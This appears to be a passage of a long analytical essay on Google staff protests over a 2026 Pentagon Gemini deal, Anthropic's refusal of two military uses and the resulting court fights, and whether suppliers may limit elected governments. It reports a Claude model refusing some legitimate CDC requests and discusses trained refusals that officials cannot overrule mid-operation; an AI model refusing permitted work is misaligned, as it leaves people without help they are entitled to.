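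At Google, Turner had decided that mass protest would not work, reasoning that the company could easily lose 100 ordinary research engineers but not a handful of stars. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

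In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind staff who signed it. The *New York Times* later reported that the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, which had already given up one military contract. Eight years later, the Maven protest still made the Pentagon wary, although the Pentagon had other suppliers.

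Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for how Google could sell AI to the government within limits. It ruled out profiling people who were not under suspicion and targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would examine contracts. Managers could overrule it, but they would have to tell all AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and Turner says they never did.

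Turner also failed to get a professional body to act. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was meeting in Paris when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. Those present voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business, and the organisers promised a poll of members. According to Turner, they never held the poll or issued a statement. One reason they gave him was that Anthropic had already stood firm without their help.

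Turner's essay is one man's account of private conversations, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of colleagues. The petition, the brief and the eventual contract are easier to confirm than his guess that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave.

In late April, when an agreement seemed close, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, and the total number of signatures later reached about a thousand. The employees argued that Google could not see what the military did with its models on a classified network, so refusing such work was the only sure way to avoid harmful uses. Their demand was much broader than the one in 2018, when employees could point to a single project and describe what it did.

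### What Google agreed to

Google's agreement with the Pentagon, reported on April 27, mentions both mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. It states that Gemini "is not intended for" these purposes and "should not" serve them. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a lawful use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to adjust any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

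Bullock thought OpenAI's contract offered a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text, and the unpublished part might undermine that guarantee. If he is right, Google accepted some of the weakest terms in 2026, even though its workers had won the most in 2018.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and plans to continue. Hassabis argued that Google must work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. Managers also reassured employees that the military would get only API access, which would let it send requests to the model without having a copy of it. Turner suspects that the requests go to servers inside the military's own secure network, where Google cannot read them. If so, Google cannot apply its test of benefits against harms, because it will not know how the military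 uses the model.

The company still turns down some work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. It is not publicly known whether pressure from employees influenced that review.

### Who resigned

Turner left after the agreement. When he published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, followed in October.

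Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reports that she became troubled by Google's cloud contract with Israel and then by the Pentagon agreement. The day after the agreement became public, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday. Other AI researchers also resigned that autumn, but mostly because they feared that AI might turn against humanity, so their departures are not evidence of a wider refusal of military work.

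There were only three named resignations, compared with a thousand signatures. Nearly a third of the AI researchers in the 2019 survey had said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. The survey answers and the resignations are not quite comparable, because Google had agreed to supply a general-purpose model, not to build a weapon, and some people may have left without explaining why. Even so, the gap suggests that far fewer people resign than expect to.

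Dean left in August to start a company with several colleagues. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge, but a note added to Turner's essay quotes a different reason, that the group wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

Liguori did have an effect on an issue other than military work. She published DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers from criticising the company for life, and Google is now considering amending it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff were still complaining about the restriction in November.

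| Episode | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Project moved to another supplier | Google let the contract end and Palantir took over much of the work |
| AI Principles, 2018 | Policy written | Google promised not to build weapons or some surveillance tools |
| JEDI, 2018 | Project moved to another supplier | Google withdrew and Microsoft won |
| Revised principles, 2025 | Policy withdrawn | Google deleted both promises |
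| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | No change at first | OpenAI signed, then promised to renegotiate parts of its deal |
| Drone contract | Project dropped | Google stopped bidding; the employees' influence is unknown |
| Google petition, brief and staff letter, 2026 | No change | Google signed, perhaps after some delay |
| Resignations over the agreement, 2026 | No change to military work | Google began reconsidering its ban on criticism |

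### Is AI talent still scarce?

Workers who fear losing their jobs are in a poor position to threaten to resign. AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, which ought to make programmers easier to replace. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) reported that more than 4,500 Google staff signed a petition for better job protection in July 2026. That is several times the number who signed the letter about classified work.

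Top researchers are still hard to replace. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep Dean and his colleagues. On the day they announced their departure, Hassabis also gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the laboratory had made no layoffs in years and worried a great deal about people leaving (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). These employees support a union and have a reason to stress their own importance, but Pichai's efforts to keep Dean support their account.

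Engineers in general used to be hard to replace, but now that is probably true of only a few hundred people or fewer. That makes collective refusal harder, because the people with the most leverage are senior, well paid and close to management. Turner feared that Google could break up a group of them by offering large bonuses to a few.

Workers' leverage also depends on how much their employer would lose by giving in, not only on how scarce their skills are. In 2018 Google could satisfy its employees without losing much. By 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. Even if Google's researchers were still as hard to replace, the company stood to lose much more by giving in to them.

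Google had also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan said that after Maven it closed many of its internal mailing lists and social network. It never clearly told staff about the Pentagon negotiations, and one DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Turner collected names for his petition by noting who had put a heart under his messages.

### The union drive in London

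Some DeepMind employees want influence that does not depend on a new petition each time. On May 5, 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's London staff. Several reports mentioned a 98% vote in favour, but only CWU members at DeepMind had voted. Google told Fortune (2026) that staff as a whole had not held a vote to unionise.

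Google declined the request two weeks later but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal that can make an employer recognise a union. The same unions had brought a separate, earlier case about Google UK, which appears in the committee's records for November 2025.

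Some reports in May put the number of staff at about 1,000, while others said at least 1,000. Steinhorn gives the most recent figure, 1,200. The committee will settle the exact number when it decides which jobs the union would cover.

No ballot had taken place by December 1. Steinhorn expected one soon but gave no date, and the process could take a while. Under the British government's *Statutory Recognition* guidance for applications from October 30, 2026, the committee must first accept the application, settle which workers it covers and decide whether they need to vote. The committee can skip the ballot if more than half of those workers already belong to the union. Otherwise, the union needs a majority of those who vote. In another CWU case, at an Apple shop in Cambridge, the committee took more than a year and then ruled against the union.

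The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armies automate killing or governments spy on people indiscriminately. Google's lawyers argue that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They are largely correct about compulsory recognition, because the law covers pay, hours and holidays. Winning a ballot would not oblige Google to discuss military contracts, but the company might agree to if it thought researchers would otherwise leave.

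Such a right would make refusal much easier for individuals, who would no longer have to resign. If enough people used it on the same project, Google would have to find replacements or give the project up. But the right would work better for a project like Maven than for Gemini. An engineer could have asked to leave the Maven team that labelled drone footage. Someone who makes Gemini better at reasoning has no separate military project to refuse, because the same work improves both the version that schools and hospitals use and the version on the Pentagon's classified network.

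## What happens when an AI company refuses a military use?

A company that sells a general-purpose model can decide which uses to allow, while most of its engineers cannot. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. Other companies accepted the department's terms, so Anthropic's refusal seems to have delayed the department's use of AI more than it limited that use.

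### How a usage policy binds a government customer

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), by Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, describes three ways Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, so Claude may refuse a request. On the commercial version, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It also requires customers to accept a usage policy.

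Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Once the department or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, the company must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using it.

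The usage policy for military customers is therefore only a promise in a contract. If an officer broke it, Anthropic would probably find out from a contractor or a newspaper, if at all. Drug makers had a similar problem when states hid who supplied their execution drugs, but those drugs expire and prisons have to buy more. An installed model keeps working, though it falls behind newer models within months, so the supplier's main leverage is its ability to withhold the next version.

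Training a model to refuse certain requests can restrict a customer without anyone having to monitor how the customer uses it, but it can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a reason to worry about Claude in wartime.

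A company can also rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic also relaxed its terms for the military. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

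### The contract and the deadline

The department did not object to these two prohibitions at first. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

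Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to March. Lin described the emails as consistently respectful. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Matters got worse when Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in that operation, and nobody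 has shown that Anthropic tried to stop it.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. He was threatening to treat Claude either as dangerous to the military or as essential to it.

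Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Claude from all its systems.

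Anthropic's refusal was narrower than most refusals to assist with executions. The company was willing to help the military fight and gather intelligence, but objected to two uses. Pfizer, which kept selling to government buyers under conditions, is a closer parallel than the American Medical Association.

### The department's case

The department's most practical argument is that a commander who plans an operation around an AI model has to know that it will work. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the Venezuelan operation gave officials another reason to doubt that they and Anthropic read the contract the same way.

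Michael also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming attack would see it as a requirement to call a software company for permission.

*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the judges who ruled for the department worried that models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, but that only partly addresses the concern, because the department will want newer versions and Anthropic shapes each of them. Testing might catch an obvious refusal, but it is hard to anticipate every situation in a war.

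The department also argued that the law already sets the proper limits. Statutes and the Constitution restrict surveillance of Americans, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement over the use of force. A phrase such as "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so a supplier that enforces its own definition could prohibit things that Congress has allowed. If each supplier banned different uses, officers would also have to remember which rules applied to which model.

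Finally, officials objected to any supplier having a veto. In the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin wrote that the department believed it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. He distinguishes between refusing to sell and selling with conditions, and the second may well be harder for an army to plan around.

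These arguments give the department good reasons to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security risk. In the San Francisco case, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If Anthropic might do that, its signature on February 27 would not have removed the danger. The department can rewrite some of the rules itself, including Directive 3000.09, which weakens the argument from existing law.

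### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have very grave consequences. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose usually has a duty to say so, and refusing to sell it for that purpose goes only a little further.

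Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date. Legislators wrote the rules before software could read and connect records about millions of people, so a programme might be lawful only because nobody had thought to forbid it. The company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it intended.

Anthropic denied wanting any part in military decisions. It had no "back door" into deployed models, could not see what the department did with them, and had accepted the great majority of military uses. The same restrictions had applied for two years while its government customers praised Claude. If the restrictions had become unacceptable, the department could have ended the contract, with Anthropic's help.

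This last point is probably the company's strongest, because it separates the right to choose a supplier from the right to punish one. The technical argument is less durable, because saying that Claude is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons implies that a better Claude might be. The objection to surveillance is closer to a doctor's principled objection to executions, which does not weaken as the doctor becomes more skilled, since a more capable model would make the problem worse.

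### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Congress sends challenges to them to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
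| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures challenged | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Refusal to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2–1, September 25 |

Lin's injunction stopped the government from carrying out the measures before her, but it did not require the department to use Claude. In August she issued a final ruling for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The older law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The department's instructions from 2012 described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements", and Anthropic did not fit that description. The law also did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic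 on work unrelated to sensitive military systems.

The judge found that the government had relied entirely on a four-page memo by Michael and had since dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. She also ruled that officials had denied the company a fair chance to respond and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. As evidence, she cited Michael's statement in the memo that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

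The government's later conduct seemed to Judge Lin inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight her ruling.

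The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the department's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they also wrote in their order that the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

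Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the September decision. The 2018 law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or deny its use. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. Anthropic might have "noble intentions", he wrote, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He rejected the point about deployed models because the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

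The law also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely to avoid the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The department had also claimed urgency to skip the usual advance notice, though Anthropic pointed out that it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The majority held that any error in skipping notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the department's reasons on March 19 and replied to them, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3.

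Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had told the lawyers in May that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of malice, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. In her dissent, she thought that "manipulate" should refer to hostile and deceptive acts, as the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" do. In her view, the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She was also concerned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to whatever the secretary demanded or risk the same designation.

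Henderson's reading seems closer to what most people would understand by a supply-chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier law, and presumably meant something by the change. But the new wording could cover more people without covering more kinds of conduct.

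The two rulings are partly compatible, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still awarded it a large contract. Officials acted only when the company rejected the clause. Lin answered the same argument by noting that the restrictions had also been in place for two years without any talk of a security risk until the dispute became public.

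Each explanation fits part of what the government did. Anthropic's refusal to sign is enough to explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes military boots from using Claude to answer customer emails. That broader ban was at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit's, which may be one reason the judges saw the dispute so differently.

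On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argues that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

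### What the refusal changed

Military use of Claude continued after February. The department had given itself 180 days to remove it, and after Lin's injunction in March the administration reportedly let government employees and contractors keep using it, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The department missed its September 1 deadline, though not by much. Its chief technology officer said that month that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic and that the rest should follow by the end of September (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

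This is a fairly quick replacement for a product that Hegseth had called exquisite, and far quicker than South Carolina's search for execution drugs. The department could choose among several suppliers of advanced models and keep using Claude while it switched. It has not published a breakdown of which models took over the work.

OpenAI was the first to benefit. Within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, it announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. The company said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and it added a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions about people. But the contract wording it published allowed use for all lawful purposes. The wording ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control,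 so it added little to the department's own rules.

After the protests in March, OpenAI said it had added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. It also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. These arrangements might give OpenAI a better view of how the military uses its models than Anthropic had. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's customer.

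Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get these terms. The department had just lost one leading supplier and needed another, and public attention made it awkward for OpenAI to sign with no limits. Google later signed an agreement whose wording on the same two uses is unenforceable, which suggests that any such effect was weak. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a weapon or a surveillance programme that stopped because Anthropic refused.

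The government has since tried to prevent similar disputes. Under NSPM-11 and the "any lawful use" clause, a company now has to raise any objections before signing a contract, because it will have little power to act on them afterwards.

Anthropic's losses are real but hard to measure. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100%. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. The forecast depended on Hegseth's ban on contractors staying in force, but Lin's injunction blocked the ban within a month. Government lawyers pointed to reports of Anthropic's rising revenue in the spring, but Lin gave these little weight because the growth came after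 her injunction.

In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs backed Anthropic, from groups that included employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. Thayer's brief was the only one supporting the department. Such support may help Anthropic with recruitment and with customers who distrust the government, but it did not persuade the majority.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. McKesson risked losing a customer when it sued Arkansas, but the state never declared the company a danger. An AI company that refuses a military use now risks losing much more than the contract in question, at least while the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law stands.

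### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A company may find it easier to refuse a foreign government. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 the company announced that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

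Microsoft said that it had checked its business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, without reading the ministry's data. It found that they supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft could switch off the services because they ran on its own servers. For Claude Gov, Anthropic had neither customer data nor such business records, and it could not switch the service off.

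Even so, Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the programme and its employees had protested for months. The withdrawal was also limited, because Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Unlike the United States, which had partly shut Anthropic out of its market, Israel did not try to shut Microsoft out, and would have found it difficult to do so.

The surveillance probably continued. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, about seven weeks before the company announced its decision. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

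## Should private professionals be able to limit an elected government?

When Pete Hegseth broke with Anthropic in February 2026, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a post that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced. State officials have made much the same complaint about drug makers. The charge is serious because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, but it mostly fails against a supplier that only declines to take part. It is stronger when nobody else can supply the state in time, or when the supplier that refuses also tries to stop others from supplying it.

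### The democratic objection

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, gave an influential version of the objection in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written days after the break. He asked what should decide how the government uses AI, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not elected and does not answer to the public. Thompson also drew a blunter argument from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasoned, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the military, and no government will tolerate that. In his view, Anthropic could accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove Amodei.

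Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, was more concerned with definitions. He asked, in a post that Thompson quotes, who decides what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", for example when a fleet sits off the coast of a country that regards it as a threat. Whoever answers such questions makes military policy. A defence official told Semafor that the department would use only models "free from ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

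Justice Samuel Alito raised the death penalty version of this objection during the argument in *Glossip* in 2015. He said opponents were free to persuade legislatures to abolish the death penalty or to ask the Court to overrule it, but asked whether, until then, judges should "countenance what amounts to a guerilla war" (Chicago-Kent College of Law, 2015). Justice Antonin Scalia blamed abolitionists for putting pressure on manufacturers, according to SCOTUSblog. CBS News' *15 states side with Nevada in drugmaker delay of execution* reported that the fifteen states that backed Nevada against Alvogen in 2018 borrowed Alito's phrase.

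Both versions rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Decisions about lethal force belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. If the state cannot do without a supplier, that supplier's refusal works as a veto.
3. A veto held by people nobody elected takes power from voters.
4. So an indispensable supplier should not refuse a lawful use.

### Who speaks for the voters?

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Amodei himself said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But legislators are accountable officials too, and the "any lawful use" clause came from a memorandum by Hegseth, not a statute. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) replied to Thompson that Congress was absent from the whole dispute.

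A use can also be lawful even though no legislature chose to allow it, as Anthropic complained about surveillance law. Amodei noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, which members of both parties in Congress have objected to. Thompson shared the worry about AI surveillance and wanted new laws and stronger oversight. That is probably the best remedy, but it doesn't settle what a supplier should do before Congress acts.

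The states had a better claim to speak for voters, because their legislatures had explicitly enacted the death penalty. They weakened that claim by hiding how they carried out executions. Missouri's voters could not judge their officials for using a pharmacy with a very poor safety record while the state concealed the pharmacy's name. Classified military work raises the same problem, although armies often have better reasons for secrecy than prisons do.

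### When does a refusal become a veto?

Someone who declines to take part withholds their own work or goods, but the state can still look elsewhere, whereas a veto stops the state from going ahead with anyone's help.

In February, Anthropic looked hard to replace. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official said. But Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told PBS that Anthropic had limited bargaining power, because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses. Daniels was right. The department found replacements within months, so Anthropic could cause a delay but not much more.

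The drug makers came closer to a veto, though only by acting together. South Carolina went 13 years without an execution, largely because no manufacturer would sell it the drugs. Even then, the legislature could authorize methods that didn't use drugs, if the courts accepted them.

Whether a supplier interferes with other people's choices matters as well as its market share. A doctor who refuses to attend an execution doesn't stop anyone else from attending. Pfizer restricted its wholesalers, but they had agreed to its terms. Alvogen went further when it asked a judge to stop Nevada from using drugs the state already had. It argued that Nevada had obtained them under false pretences, according to Fierce Pharma's *States say Alvogen lawsuit is part of a 'guerilla' war*. A company that sued to take back a product it had willingly sold would be obstructing the state unless the buyer had done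 something wrong of this kind.

It also matters when a company sets its restrictions. A company that let an army come to depend on its software and then added restrictions in the middle of a war would be exploiting that dependence. Thayer accuses Anthropic of something similar, wanting the benefits of being embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". But Anthropic's two restrictions were there from the start, and it was the department that asked for new terms.

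Anthropic's position is weaker when it trains Claude to refuse a task than when it forbids the task by contract. An officer can break a contract term in an emergency and argue about it later, but cannot overrule a model that refuses. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Few people would want that restriction removed, but the same technique could take other choices away from officials, who might discover this only during an operation. If the supplier discloses its restrictions and lets the customer test for them, the customer can at least decide whether to buy.

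A refusal crosses the line when the state has no adequate substitute in the time it reasonably needs, or when the supplier works to keep substitutes away. The state can lack a substitute without any bad intent on the supplier's part. Democracies have dealt with this by passing laws that require railways and telephone companies to serve all customers. Such a law applies to every firm in the same position, and voters can see it and demand its repeal. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, at least gives the government a congressionally approved power to compel supply. Punishing one company for the terms it offers is harder to defend on democratic grounds.

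### Do refusals take power from voters?

Alito's list of legitimate ways to oppose the death penalty left out refusing to sell one's own product. But he was asking whether judges should let the resulting shortage help prisoners in court. Dorf on Law's *Justices Alito and Scalia Liken Death Penalty Opponents to Terrorists* (2015) replied that the campaigners were not acting as the prisoners' agents, so it made little sense to hold their tactics against the prisoners. The post compared Alito's reasoning to a government's policy of never paying ransom, to discourage kidnappers. Even if that reasoning is sound, it does not mean that a drug company has a duty to sell.

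The states' complaint is stronger against European governments. American voters had no say over the Italian officials who demanded guarantees from Hospira. A country may control what its own factories export, but this was one government putting pressure on another. That needs a different defence from a professional's refusal.

In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) answered three charges arising from the Anthropic dispute. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, and recorded the episode the day before Judge Lin's injunction in March.

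The investor Marc Andreessen made the charge of hypocrisy, saying that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that supporting public oversight of AI does not commit anyone to supporting whatever a government demands. A city may give its fire chief the power to close streets for safety and still object if the chief closes them to collect bribes. Wiblin's reply succeeds because Andreessen's charge holds only if people must accept or reject government control as a whole.

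Wiblin answered Thompson's charge of naivety by saying that a government's reaction can be predictable without being acceptable, which is surely right. He also doubted that officials acted out of fear of a private rival to the military, since they would then presumably have proposed legislation and worried about the whole industry, not one company in a contract dispute. This is a good reply to Thompson's account of the motive, but it doesn't show that resistance was wise. Wiblin thought Anthropic would probably win an injunction and might set a precedent that protected other AI companies. Anthropic got the injunction, but in September the D.C. Circuit set the opposite precedent under a broader law. Unless the full court changes that, this part of Wiblin's reply looks too hopeful.

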